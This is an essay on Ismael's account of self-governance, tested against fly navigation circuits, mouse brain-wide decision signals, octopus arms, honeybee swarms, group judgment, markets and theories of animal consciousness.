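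Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, put the rotation at 67.5° each way. If the fly is facing an angle e to the right of its goal, the match is cos(e + 67.5°) on the right side and cos(e − 67.5°) on the left. Subtracting the left from the right gives −1.85 sin e.

| Direction the fly is facing | Match on the right | Match on the left | Right minus left | Resulting turn |
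|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | None |
| 30° left of the goal | 0.79 | −0.13 | 0.92 | Right |
| 90° right of the goal | −0.92 | 0.92 | −1.85 | Left |
| Directly away from the goal | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 | None |

In the last row, a fly facing exactly the wrong way gets no command to turn, but real flies turn quickly in that position. Westeinde and colleagues traced this to a related group, the PFL2 cells, which are most active when the fly faces away from its goal. When the researchers activated these cells, the flies turned faster, often in an unpredictable direction, and stopped walking forwards. In the researchers' model, the PFL2 cells amplify any small difference between left and right. The fly therefore corrects large errors quickly and small ones gently, which helps it avoid overshooting.

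#### Moving the mark on the fly's chart

Anatomy had already suggested much of this. *Olfactory navigation in arthropods* reports that the fan-shaped body, the part of the insect brain that contains the FC2 cells, appears to have far fewer outputs than inputs, as we would expect where information converges. The wiring diagram in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex* also suggested that the comparison cells could turn a fly towards its goal. But wiring shows only what a circuit could do, so the researchers had to interfere with the circuit to find out what it does.

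Mussells Pires and colleagues first separated heading from goal by suddenly rotating the scene by 90°. The heading bump moved by about 90°, but the goal bump, on average, stayed where it was. They analysed trials in which the fly then turned back to its old course, so its goal had presumably not changed.

Next, they used a laser to activate the goal cells at one of two places, about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. If position there represents direction, the two places should correspond to roughly opposite goals. The headings that flies adopted for the two places differed by 166° on average. Each fly responded consistently, but the same stimulation made different flies walk in different directions, because each fly's brain aligns its internal compass with the surroundings differently.

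In another experiment, the flies could see the bar and also felt wind from a constant direction, and they walked upwind. After the wind stopped, the researchers moved the bar to the opposite side, and the flies typically turned until they faced the earlier upwind direction again. They had learned a direction using the wind and were now finding it by sight.

When the researchers blocked the output of the heading cells, flies still walked upwind while the wind was blowing but didn't keep to that direction once it stopped. They needed the compass to follow a remembered direction, but not to respond to wind they could feel. Blocking about ten of the 24 comparison cells had a smaller effect. These flies held about one fewer of the six wind directions than normal flies did, which was close to what the model predicted.

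For walking direction, the fly's circuit meets all four conditions for a hub, at least modestly. It can use both wind and sight, represents heading and goal separately in outside-world coordinates, and influences turning and forward speed. Changing the goal signal changes the fly's course.

However, the circuit is more like a compass and a course to steer than a chart. It represents directions, and these experiments don't show that it represents places or the routes between them. Mussells Pires and colleagues also sometimes saw the goal bump drift while the fly's longer-term goal seemed unchanged, so the brain may store that goal somewhere else. The experiments also don't show how a fly comes to have one goal rather than another. They support Ismael's 2010 account of steering by a self-representational loop much better than her 2014 account of deliberation.

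### Decision signals across the mouse brain

Researchers can't yet trace a mouse's decisions through its brain in such detail, but they can record from a large part of it. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes work by the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration in which 12 laboratories ran the same experiment on 139 mice.

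In each trial, a pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen. If the mouse turned a wheel the correct way with its paws, the pattern slid to the middle and the mouse got a drop of water. Some patterns were faint, and on some trials no pattern was visible. The mice could still do better than chance on those trials, because one side was correct 80% of the time for 20 to 100 trials in a row. They chose correctly on about 59% of the trials with no visible pattern.

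The researchers inserted 699 probes covering 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 units, some of which mixed signals from several neurons. Of all the units, 75,708 met strict standards for single neurons. The main analyses used 201 areas.

Only 0.5% of the neurons responded differently to left and right patterns in the first tenth of a second, after the researchers controlled for the choice the mouse went on to make. About 4% varied with the coming choice in the tenth of a second before the wheel moved. Some of the strongest choice signals were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and many parts of the cortex had weaker ones. The researchers could detect the wheel's speed in 163 of the 201 areas, and the difference between reward and error in nearly all of them.

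Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the results rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems serves a given behaviour. This is a reasonable conclusion about which areas take part, but it doesn't show that control is distributed, because a central decision can also leave traces throughout the brain. When a ship's officers decide to head north, the helmsman, the engine crew and the person writing the log all soon know about the order. Someone observing any one of them could predict the turn, although only the officers made the decision.

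A similar thing could happen in a mouse. Brains send copies of movement commands to other areas, for example to prepare them for the sensations the movement will cause. Meshulam and colleagues say that the choice signals may include such copies, and that their data can't determine whether different systems make specific contributions to the decision. A signal that lets an experimenter predict a choice carries information only in Ismael's thin sense, and may have no influence on the choice.

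The timing of the signals doesn't show whether there is a hub either. Some of the earliest choice signals appeared almost simultaneously in the thalamus and the cortex. The researchers also tested whether activity in one area helped to predict later activity in another, and found that most of these relations ran in both directions. Ismael expects two-way influence between a hub and the parts it directs, but we would also expect it in a network without a hub.

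Experiments that change the signals would be more informative. Meshulam and colleagues note that researchers have sometimes silenced areas that seemed important for a decision without much effect on behaviour. Those areas may have held only copies of the decision signal, or other areas may have taken over their work. Suppose an experimenter reversed the choice signal in one area just before the mouse moved. If the signals elsewhere also reversed and the mouse turned the wheel the other way, that area would be part of a hub or feed into one. If many areas could each shift the odds slightly but none could reverse the choice alone, the decision would be more like a vote, and we would have to find out whether anything in the brain combines the areas' influences.

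### What an octopus's arms can do alone

The octopus seems to be the best case against a hub in an animal's nervous system. According to *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms*, about 330 million of its 500 million neurons lie outside the brain. Its arms contain much of the circuitry that moves them.

Researchers have shown this by studying severed arms. A whole octopus reaches for something by sending a bend along its arm towards the tip. *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion* reports that a severed arm makes the same movement in response to brief electrical stimulation of its nerve cord. Severed arms also grip and probe, and they pull back from harmful contact. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes another experiment, in which severed arms accepted a sardine but rejected one soaked in quinine, a bitter and noxious chemical.

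Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale (2024), in *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms*, found that the main nerve cord of an octopus arm consists of repeated segments, and that several neighbouring segments must act together to control the arm's muscles. *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement* describes recordings from a detached arm that was still moving. The number of nerve impulses in the first tenth of a second after stimulation helped predict the movement that followed.

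But carrying out a movement is different from deciding where to aim it. An octopus arm can bend in an almost unlimited number of ways, yet the brain may need to set only three or four variables for a reach, much as a ship's officer orders a heading and leaves the steering to the helmsman. Two variables set the direction of the arm's base, one moves the bend along the arm, and another may control how much the arm lengthens. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* compares the arms' circuits with the human spinal cord, which can also produce rhythmic movements and reflexes with little help from the brain.

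The brain also influences reactions that the arms can produce alone. When researchers removed the upper part of an octopus's brain, the animal no longer rejected objects. It could still reject them if the researchers left one region of that part, the inferior frontal system, in place. The lower part of the brain therefore seems to suppress the arms' rejection reflex, while the inferior frontal system promotes it.

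#### Guiding one arm by sight

There was still a reason to doubt that an octopus's brain could direct a particular arm. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* describes experiments in which researchers stimulated the brain's highest movement centres. They could make several arms perform the same movement, but couldn't make a specific arm move on its own. These centres don't seem to contain a point-by-point map of the body like the one in a human brain. The zoologist Martin Wells had argued that octopuses have no way to work out where a single arm is. If he was right, an octopus couldn't combine what it saw with information about its arm's position, and so wouldn't meet the first condition for a hub.

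In 2011, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues tested whether octopuses can use sight to direct one arm through a complex movement. They used a transparent maze with room for only one arm, which the octopus had to guide into whichever of three compartments carried a visual mark. Octopuses learned to do this. In 2020, Gutnick and colleagues reported that octopuses could also learn which way to send an arm inside a maze they couldn't see into, using information from the arm itself.

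These results count against the idea that each arm is an independent agent. They also show why the missing body map is weaker evidence for that idea than it seems, since an octopus's brain may be able to represent a target without representing every part of the arm that reaches for it. However, the experiments don't show how the octopus represents the target, or whether it does so independently of its own position.

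In the wild, octopuses use sight to reach places where food is likely, then feel around in crevices with several arms at once. Nerves outside the brain can coordinate some of this activity between arms. *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System* attributes control of the arms and suckers to both the nervous system in the arm and movement centres in the brain. An octopus therefore looks like the mixture Ismael describes, with a larger self-organised share than most vertebrates have.

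### Several controllers with none on top

Some philosophers doubt that control must be central, distributed or a mixture of the two. Bich and Bechtel (2026), in *Autonomy and Heterarchy*, note that people often assume control in organisms is arranged like a pyramid. They propose a heterarchy instead, in which several controllers can act on the same process and on one another, with none in charge of the rest. A controller, in their sense, is a mechanism that responds to a condition inside or outside the organism by adjusting how another mechanism works.

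The human heart is an example of shared control. Cells in the heart produce a beat by themselves, nerves from the brainstem slow it down or speed it up, and adrenaline from glands above the kidneys also speeds it up. Sensors in the arteries detect changes in blood pressure, and their signals affect how the brainstem responds. Bich and Bechtel use examples from single-celled and many-celled organisms to argue that arrangements of this general kind can coordinate an organism's activities without central organisation. Bechtel and Bich describe the result as an integrated network of controllers that has built up through evolution.

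They also apply this idea to decisions. Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, trace decision-making to the control that every organism needs to stay alive. This is a much weaker notion of a decision than Ismael's all-things-considered judgment, since even a bacterium that changes how it swims could qualify. Huang and Bechtel, in *A Phylogenetic Perspective on Distributed Decision-Making Mechanisms*, extend the argument to humans, claiming that many mechanisms throughout the nervous system make our decisions, contrary to the common assumption that the higher areas of the cortex do. The strong choice signals in the mouse's hindbrain fit this view, but they would also fit a decision made centrally and then sent to the hindbrain.

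Ismael already allows for much of what Bich and Bechtel describe, since she doubts that any system could run everything through its centre. A heterarchy concerns which mechanisms control which, whereas a hub concerns where information comes together, so a hub could be one controller among several. The fly's steering circuit may be such a hub. In 8% of trials, activating the comparison cells on one side failed to make the fly turn that way, and flies that had been standing still were slower or less likely to follow a new goal. Other parts of the nervous system apparently influence whether the fly carries out the circuit's commands.

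A harder case for Ismael would be an animal with several partial models and nothing that combines them. It would be like a ship whose bridge crew uses a chart to choose a course while its engine-room crew uses a separate record to manage fuel. Each crew can overrule the other in some circumstances, and they settle conflicts by adjusting to each other's actions. Ismael's scale measures how much of a system's behaviour passes through its centre, and it doesn't cover systems with several centres. For such an animal, heterarchy would be a third option.

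One way to look for such an animal is to test whether its preferences run in a circle. It might choose food over warmth, warmth over safety, and safety over food. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch introduced the word "heterarchy" into brain science in 1945 to describe such preferences. No ranking of outcomes can represent them, and Ismael's 2014 definition requires a ranking. An experimenter would have to keep the animal's hunger, cold and fear at the same levels for every pair of options, because otherwise its ranking might have changed between choices. If the circle remained, it would suggest that the nervous system settles each conflict separately instead of comparing all the options on a single scale.

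## When does a group of agents become one agent?

A group comes closest to being one agent when it can form judgments of its own, keep them consistent and get its members to act on them. Many groups do only part of this. A court, for example, issues judgments but relies on other people to enforce them. A swarm of honeybees can choose a new home and fly there without stating any judgments.

### Opinions that belong to the group

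According to Ismael, courts, juries and electorates have opinions of their own because they have procedures that turn their members' views into a single official pronouncement. Before a referendum, millions of people may have opinions on the question, but she says there is no collective "yes" or "no" until the voting process produces one. In her view, even "the will of the people" has no definite meaning without a rule for working it out from individual opinions.

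An election's result can depend on the voting rule. Suppose 40% of voters put Avery first, 35% put Blake first and 25% put Cole first, and all of Cole's supporters prefer Blake to Avery. If the candidate with the most first choices wins, Avery is elected. If the top two go to a second round, Blake wins by 60% to 40%. The voters' preferences are the same in both cases, so studying the voters alone would not show whom the people had chosen. Similarly, as Ismael put it in 2006, we would be disappointed if we searched the bench for the one judge who makes the court's decisions.

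A group may form its opinion through a more complex procedure than counting votes. Ismael notes that jurors may change their votes when a straw poll shows which way the jury is leaning, so the jury's apparent opinion affects the individual opinions it is based on.

She also holds that all such pronouncements make themselves true, as a jury's verdict does, because the group hasn't decided until somebody announces the decision on its behalf. But the announcement only makes it true that the group has decided something. A guilty verdict makes it true that the jury has convicted the defendant, but not that the defendant committed the crime.

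Because Ismael treats a group with a collective voice as an intentional system in its own right, she holds it responsible for being consistent and for whatever its pronouncements together imply. She accepts that courts often fall short of this, as people do, but they have ways of finding and correcting their inconsistencies. In her 2010 paper, she was more cautious and said only that we need to understand self-governance before we can fully understand whether groups have selves or beliefs.

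### Three judges and two questions

A group can be inconsistent even when all its members are consistent. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a company must pay damages. By law, it must pay if and only if it had a valid contract and broke the terms.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the company break its terms? | Must it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
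| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. The philosopher Philip Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma, generalising from court cases that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had analysed.

Such cases need not be rare. There are four ways to answer the first two questions, so three judges can answer them in 64 ways, and six of these produce the dilemma. If every combination were equally likely, the dilemma would arise about 9% of the time, and the figure would approach 25% for a very large group. Real judges don't answer at random, so these figures only illustrate how easily the problem can arise.

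In 2002 Pettit and the political theorist Christian List proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any consistent views members might hold, give every member equal weight, and settle each proposition by the same rule, based only on what members think about that proposition. No such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of judgments on questions connected like these.

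The court therefore can't follow the majority on all three questions and stay consistent. If the judges vote only on whether the company must pay, the company wins two to one, but the court can't justify the result with the majority's answers to the other two questions. If they vote on the contract and the breach and then apply the law, the company must pay, although two of the three judges think it shouldn't.

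A group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In one of Pettit's examples, workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable. If each of three workers doubts a different point, all three oppose the sacrifice. But each point still has a two-to-one majority, so the group would approve the sacrifice if it decided by voting on each point separately.

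List and Pettit concluded in *Group Agency* (2011) that, to be a rational agent, a group must sometimes let its judgment on a question depart from its members' majority view. They don't think this requires a mysterious group mind, since the group's judgments as a whole still depend on what its members think and do. One procedure they discuss is for the group to vote, check the result against its record of earlier judgments and, if they conflict, decide which to give up.

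Critics of realism about group agents can accept all this and still deny that the group believes anything. The philosopher K. Brad Wray argues that groups accept propositions instead of believing them. A court can adopt a position because it has to give a ruling, whereas a person can't usually come to believe something just because it would be useful. Judge B might announce, as the court's position, that the company must pay, while still being convinced that it need not.

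List and Pettit can reply that predicting what a group will do often requires knowing the group's own judgments. Someone who knew only that two judges opposed damages would expect the wrong ruling from a court that votes on each premise. But someone who also knew the judges' other answers and the court's procedure would predict the ruling correctly without attributing a belief to the court. The dilemma therefore shows that a group's official position can differ from the majority's opinion, but not that the group has beliefs like a person's.

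The objection also reveals a weakness in Ismael's comparison between courts and brains. Judges, unlike neurons, have their own opinions about the case and their own reasons for following the court's procedure or resigning in protest. A court's unity therefore depends partly on decisions its members keep making for themselves.

### How a swarm chooses a home

A honeybee swarm is a harder case because it makes one decision and acts on it without any announcement. In spring, a queen and about half her workers leave their hive and gather in a cluster, usually on a branch. Seeley says in *The astonishing behavioural versatility of nest-site scouts* that several hundred scouts explore about 70 square kilometres and find a dozen or more possible homes.

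The swarm then chooses as follows:

1. A scout that has found a good cavity returns and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster, which indicates the direction and distance of the site.
2. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it too. Better sites tend to receive more dancing.
3. Scouts butt their heads against dancers and give a short vibration, known as a stop signal, that makes them more likely to stop dancing.
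4. When enough scouts have gathered at one site, some return to the cluster and make a piping sound. This prompts the other bees to warm their flight muscles to about 35 °C.
5. The swarm takes off and flies to the site.

The German zoologist Martin Lindauer discovered that scout bees dance for nest sites. Seeley, Visscher and Passino explain in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* that he noticed dancers on a swarm carried no nectar or pollen, so they were apparently not advertising food.

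To find out how scouts use the stop signal, Seeley (2011) and five colleagues took two swarms to an island with almost no natural nest sites and offered each swarm two identical boxes. They marked the scouts at one box with pink paint and those at the other with yellow, then recorded which scouts gave stop signals to which dancers.

| Stage | Signals from scouts for the other box | Signals from scouts for the same box |
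|---|---|---|
| Choosing a box | 213 | 24 |
| Preparing to leave | 185 | 210 |

While the swarms were choosing, about 90% of the stop signals came from scouts for the rival box. Once the bees were preparing to leave, the scouts no longer targeted their rivals. Seeley's team suggest that the signals then stop recruitment, which helps to keep all the scouts on the cluster for take-off. In two other swarms given only one box each, 26% of dancers received stop signals during the choice, compared with 66% in the swarms with two boxes.

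#### Breaking a tie

Stop signals can prevent a deadlock between equally good sites. A simple model shows how. Let a and b be the shares of scouts committed to each site, and u the share committed to neither:

da/dt = gu + rua − la − cab

db/dt = gu + rub − lb − cab

Here g is the rate at which uncommitted scouts discover each site for themselves, r measures recruitment by dancing, l is the rate at which scouts lose interest, and c measures the effect of stop signals from the other side. Subtracting one equation from the other gives:

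d(a − b)/dt = (ru − l)(a − b)

A small lead therefore grows only if ru is greater than l. Suppose g is 0.1, r is 1 and l is 0.2. Without stop signals, the sides balance at about 42% of scouts each, leaving 16% uncommitted. Since ru is then 0.16, which is less than l, any chance lead fades. With stop signals at c = 1, the sides balance at about 31% each, leaving 38% uncommitted. A chance lead now grows, because the stop signals have freed more scouts and the larger side recruits them faster.

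If scouts also headbutted dancers for their own site, the larger side would lose more dancers than the smaller one, and in this model its lead would always fade. Discover's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind* reports the same pattern in the research team's own model, which reached a decision only when each side's scouts headbutted the other side's dancers.

#### How the scouts know when to leave

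Scouts might start piping when all the dancers agree, or when enough scouts have gathered at one site. In *Choosing a home*, Seeley and Visscher (2003) tested these ideas by placing two nest boxes 250 metres from a swarm, in different directions, and counting the scouts at each. Across four swarms, piping consistently began when 10 to 15 or more scouts were at one of the boxes.

Agreement among the dancers was neither necessary nor sufficient for piping to start. On one day, piping started twice in the same swarm while the dancing was almost evenly divided. Seeley and Visscher say only that scouts may respond to the number of bees at a site, and these observations don't prove it. Later work supports this explanation, and *Moving without a purpose* states that only scouts that have sensed a quorum of bees at a site pipe.

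### Which of Ismael's conditions does the swarm fail?

The swarm comes closer to self-governance than an ant trail does. The bees use dances to describe different sites in a common format and on the same surface. This process resolves the conflict between sites, and the piping prepares thousands of bees for a single action. The swarm therefore has much of what Ismael calls dynamical unity.

A honeybee swarm choosing a nest has no hub. Each dance describes one site, and no bee or process combines the dances into a representation of all the options. Scouts at one nest box may sense how many others are there, but not how many are at the rival box. The swarm compares the sites only through the growth and decline of the groups of scouts. *The anti-waggle dance* (2015) describes nest choice as a classic self-organising behaviour, with the waggle dance as positive feedback and the stop signal as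 negative feedback.

The swarm also never takes a collective position on whether a cavity is large enough or its entrance small enough, because each scout responds to such features before dancing. The swarm makes one choice and has no set of judgments to keep consistent, so it can't face the discursive dilemma.

Ismael's 2014 requirement, an all-things-considered judgment about the good of the whole, is the hardest to apply. During Seeley and Visscher's observations, piping stopped twice when storm clouds darkened the sky, although many scouts were still at the box and, the second time, the dancers were still unanimous. This may only require each scout to stop piping in poor weather, so the swarm could look like it had sensibly decided to postpone the flight without anything weighing the risks for the swarm.

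Ismael still faces a challenge. Seeley's team point out that the swarm works much like a leading model of decisions in the primate brain, in which groups of neurons accumulate evidence and inhibit one another until one reaches a threshold. If a monkey decides this way, it seems the swarm does too. Ismael could grant that both make decisions, since she expects self-governing systems to contain self-organising ones. But the swarm's decision leads straight to take-off, so to maintain her distinction she would need to show that the monkey's decision enters a wider model that guides its other actions.

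### Markets without aims

People have argued about central control most fiercely in economics. Ismael counts a free market as purely self-organising and a centrally planned economy as self-governing. She says it may be useful to talk about what a market wants, but we shouldn't take such talk literally, just as we shouldn't for termites.

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of this knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle today or which ship is about to sail half empty. It is scattered among millions of people and soon goes out of date. Prices let people adjust to one another without collecting all this knowledge. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises, so manufacturers use less of it. Most of them don't need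 to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

Butos and McQuade (2017) compare Hayek with Michael Polanyi, who opposed government plans to manage science in the 1930s and 1940s. Polanyi considered scientific communities self-governing and thought central control would destroy them. In Ismael's terminology he was defending self-organisation, so "self-governing" can describe opposite arrangements.

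Hayek's argument challenges Ismael's claim that central models make systems flexible. A change in price can redirect thousands of firms within days, while a planning office may still be waiting for reports. However, each firm is itself a self-governing system. A manufacturer checks its stocks, orders and costs before switching from tin to aluminium. Some of the group's adaptability therefore comes from its members, as it does in a colony of ants that can navigate individually.

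Hayek's claim is about coordination and Ismael's is about goals, so both could be right. Planners might aim to supply every household with bread and fail because they don't know which bakeries have working ovens. A market might supply the bread even though nobody in it aims to feed every household. But if wheat became more profitable as fuel and bread grew scarce, prices would adjust as smoothly as before, and nothing in the market would treat the shortage as a failure to reach its goal.

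The computer that matches everybody's orders on a stock exchange works more like the sliding board under the metronomes than like a hub. It combines the traders' actions without comparing the result with a target for the economy. A central bank, by contrast, measures inflation, compares it with a target such as 2%, and raises or lowers interest rates in response. An economy with a central bank is therefore mostly self-organising, with a small amount of self-governance.

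### Can a complex society govern itself?

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who taught a seminar on complexity with Ismael, adopted her distinction but doubted that a modern society can steer itself as a whole. In *What Might Democratic Self-Governance in a Complex Social World Look Like?* (2019), he separates making decisions from governing. A legislature makes decisions if it can reliably change the law. To govern, it must also observe how society is working, judge that some other state would be better, and act in ways that reliably make that state more likely.

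He thinks complexity interferes with both observation and action. To illustrate the problem with observation, he imagines shoes that pinch because they have good arch supports. The wearers complain about their toes, not knowing that the supports are saving them from crippling backaches. A government that acted on the complaints would make things worse. Citizens may similarly know which rules annoy them but not what else those rules do.

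Action is difficult because the effect of one rule depends on the others. Two reforms might each help alone but do harm together, and 20 possible reforms can be combined in more than a million ways. People also respond to new rules in different ways, whereas the currents around a ship don't change in response to the crew's orders. Gaus imagines three societies that all obey a rule against using religious arguments in debates about basic justice. In one, religious citizens withdraw from politics. In another, they remain active, and in the third, secular citizens become more contemptuous of religion.

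Gaus considers two ways around the problem. One is to divide society into parts and improve each separately, but he argues that human systems tend to become more interconnected as they develop. The first jet engine, for example, had one moving part, while modern ones have more than 22,000 and depend on many other technologies. The other way is to test policies in controlled trials. He replies, following Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, that a trial shows that a policy worked in one place, not that it will work elsewhere.

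Gaus is more hopeful about groups that form to solve a pressing shared problem, an idea he takes from the political economists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom. Neighbours worried about crime may disagree about much else, but they agree on what they want to change and can tell whether it has changed. They will also tolerate some side effects. Such groups can range from a neighbourhood to the whole world. Because their solutions may harm outsiders, Gaus thinks they need a framework of general rights and rules, but he doesn't expect it to steer society towards a chosen result.

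His argument is strongest against plans to guide a whole society towards an ideal. He allows that a policy may succeed if we care about only one outcome and there aren't too many feedbacks, so he leaves more room for ordinary government than his word "hopeless" suggests. His standard for self-governance is also stricter than Ismael's. She requires a central process to play some part in guiding behaviour, but explicitly leaves open how effective it is. On her account, a society could be an agent with only limited control over its future.

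Ismael also says that real armies and planned economies mix central direction with self-organisation, and that the hard part of designing an institution is finding the right balance. A small business may find it by trial and error.

In one of Elinor Ostrom's best-known cases, fishers at Alanya in Turkey were fighting in the 1970s over the best places to fish. After more than a decade of trial and error, they agreed on a list of named fishing spots. Each September they drew lots for the spots, then moved along one spot each day so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. Nobody directed the fishers' search for this arrangement, but once they had it, they used a shared list and a common rule to decide where each boat went.

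## Does central control bear on consciousness and moral status?

In her account of self-governance, Ismael makes no claim about which systems are conscious. Her 2016 book compares a person to a corporation, and as Hoefer points out, a corporation isn't conscious. Its board members are, but Ismael can't use that to explain how people govern themselves without putting little conscious people inside the brain. Deng and Landsman note that she declines to say whether her comparison has any implications for how consciousness arises. They find this surprising because she wants a position between Descartes's belief in a soul and the denial that selves exist.

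If a corporation governs itself without feeling anything, then having a hub isn't enough for consciousness. But a particular kind of hub might be enough, and some scientists argue that animals have experiences because their brains contain one. They mean consciousness in its most basic sense, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel described as there being something it is like to be the creature. An animal that feels pain is conscious in this sense even if it never reflects on the pain.

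### Choosing what to do next

The neuroscientist Björn Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, argues that experience depends on how a nervous system is arranged, not on its size or complexity. A box jellyfish steers with four partly independent pacemakers, and he sees no reason to think it experiences anything. An animal with movable eyes and many needs faces a harder problem, and his argument starts there:

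1. Food, shelter and mates are rarely in the same place, and getting each one takes different behaviour, so the animal has to choose between actions.
2. It also has to choose between targets, which may move or disappear.
3. The best choice depends on its needs, on the available targets and on the state of its body. A thirsty animal between two pools should consider how far away each one is, which way it is already running and how much energy it has left.
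4. It can choose more efficiently if it brings all this information together in one format.
5. When the animal turns its eyes or head, the scene shifts as if the world had moved. The model therefore has to remove the effects of the animal's own movement, so that it represents a moving body in a stable world.
6. A model with this structure, which represents a body in a world from a single point of view and under the influence of the animal's needs, is what we call experience.

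Merker uses breathing to support the link between experience and choice. We usually breathe without noticing, but we feel panic when the gases in our blood reach dangerous levels. He explains that this is the only time we might have to act on our surroundings, for example by climbing out of a pit full of carbon dioxide.

Like Ismael's hub, this model combines information from the senses, separates the animal from its surroundings and guides action. But it represents the present situation, not imagined alternatives, so an animal could have such a model without making long-term plans or all-things-considered judgments. The model also has to include the animal's needs, which a guided missile doesn't have.

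The first five steps give good reasons for an animal to have a central model. They don't show that having one feels like anything, so the sixth step needs separate evidence.

### Can there be experience without a cortex?

Merker places the basic model in the upper brainstem, beneath the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that most neuroscientists associate with consciousness. The superior colliculus, part of the upper brainstem, contains layered maps of space from sight, hearing and touch. Nearby regions supply information about the animal's needs and possible actions. The nerve cells that directly drive the muscles all lie at or below this level, so everything the cortex contributes to behaviour must pass through a narrow stretch of brainstem.

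His evidence comes partly from surgery. By 1954 Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper had reviewed 750 epilepsy operations, in which patients stayed awake under local anaesthetic. Removing even large areas of cortex never interrupted the patients' consciousness. Rats that lose their whole cortex still groom, play, swim and mate, and a casual observer might notice nothing wrong with them.

In another experiment, a cat that had lost the visual areas on one side of its cortex stopped responding to anything on the opposite side of its view. When researchers then removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side, the cat could again turn towards moving objects. Its apparent blindness had come partly from a disturbed balance in the midbrain, so losing an ability after damage to the cortex doesn't prove that the ability belongs to the cortex.

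Merker also studied children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cortex before birth. He read more than 26,000 messages from an online group for their families and spent a week with five of the children. They smiled, laughed, cried and preferred familiar people, toys and tunes. Some could work a switch to start a favourite toy. Small areas of cortex often survive, but he doubts that they explain the behaviour, because the children generally hear better than they see even though visual cortex survives more often than auditory cortex.

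#### Objections to the brainstem theory

In a commentary published with Merker's article, the neuroscientists Susanne Watkins and Geraint Rees point out that the children might respond to their surroundings without being conscious of them. Researchers usually rely on people's reports to establish what they experience, and these children can't give any.

Watkins and Rees also cite blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they can't see. Moving objects in the blind area can activate the superior colliculus, so activity there doesn't seem to be enough for conscious sight. It may not be necessary either, since some people remain aware after damage to the colliculus on both sides of the brain, and people can see colours that stimulate only the eye's short-wavelength cones, which have no direct connection to the colliculus.

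These are good objections to treating the colliculus as the gateway to all conscious sight, but they are less decisive against the idea that a wider brainstem system supports some form of experience. In another commentary, Francisco Aboitiz and colleagues doubt that this level could support much experience, because the colliculus detects movement and changes in brightness but not what objects are. Merker accepts that the colliculus's "world" would contain no solid objects. He says he is asking whether any experience is possible without a cortex, not how rich it would be.

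Other critics think he set the standard for consciousness too low or looked for the wrong mechanism. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) objects that his definition leaves out self-reflection, which makes his conclusion less surprising. In *Consciousness without corticocentrism*, Edelman (2007) agrees that function matters more than having a cortex, but thinks consciousness appeared with complex interactions like those between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the forebrain.

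*Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes the brainstem theory as a minority view, although the evidence doesn't rule it out. More researchers think the upper brainstem enables consciousness by keeping the cortex working, just as a power supply keeps a radio playing but doesn't produce the music.

### The case for insects

The philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron use this theory to argue that insects are conscious. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, start from the claim that the midbrain and nearby structures give vertebrates the capacity for experience by modelling the moving animal in its surroundings. They then argue that an insect's brain does the same work with different parts:

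| Function | In vertebrates | In insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving animal in space | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Tracking its needs | Hypothalamus | Clusters of cells that modify other cells' activity |
| Using past experience | Several areas of the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Settling competition between actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum |

One argument holds that the midbrain gives vertebrates the capacity for experience, and that insects have this capacity too because their brains are similar in the relevant way. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* describes this as an argument from analogy backed by a specific theory. The comparison of brains could therefore be accurate and the conclusion still false, if the midbrain doesn't give vertebrates this capacity.

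The same reasoning excludes some animals. According to Conscious Entities' *Insect thoughts* (2016), Barron and Klein deny consciousness to animals with decentralised responses, such as jellyfish, and to those that centralise their processing but lack the right model. They suggested the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has a simple brain, as an example of the second group. It moves around more when hungry, but there is no evidence that it heads for a place where it remembers finding food, as a hungry bee can. Søvik and Perry (2016) also require a centralised nervous system, which they say rules out animals outside Bilateria, the large group that includes insects, octopuses and vertebrates.

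Merker had contrasted insects with vertebrates: an ant's body can survive without its brain and perform many complex movements if suitably stimulated, whereas a vertebrate without a brain dies within seconds. This shows that much of an ant's control is local, but it doesn't refute Klein and Barron. As Merker notes, the brainless ant acts without relation to anything at a distance, so it may have lost the very model they have in mind. The fruit fly's steering circuit also gives their analogy some support, since it combines a heading with a goal, although researchers haven't shown how the fly's needs set that goal.

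#### Could insects be natural zombies?

Several critics accept that insects may have these functions but ask why insects couldn't perform them without any awareness. The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson calls such creatures "natural zombies". Klein and Barron (2016) reply in *Insect consciousness* that science will eventually show why this apparent gap between function and experience is misleading. That is a prediction, so it won't persuade someone who doubts that any function can guarantee experience.

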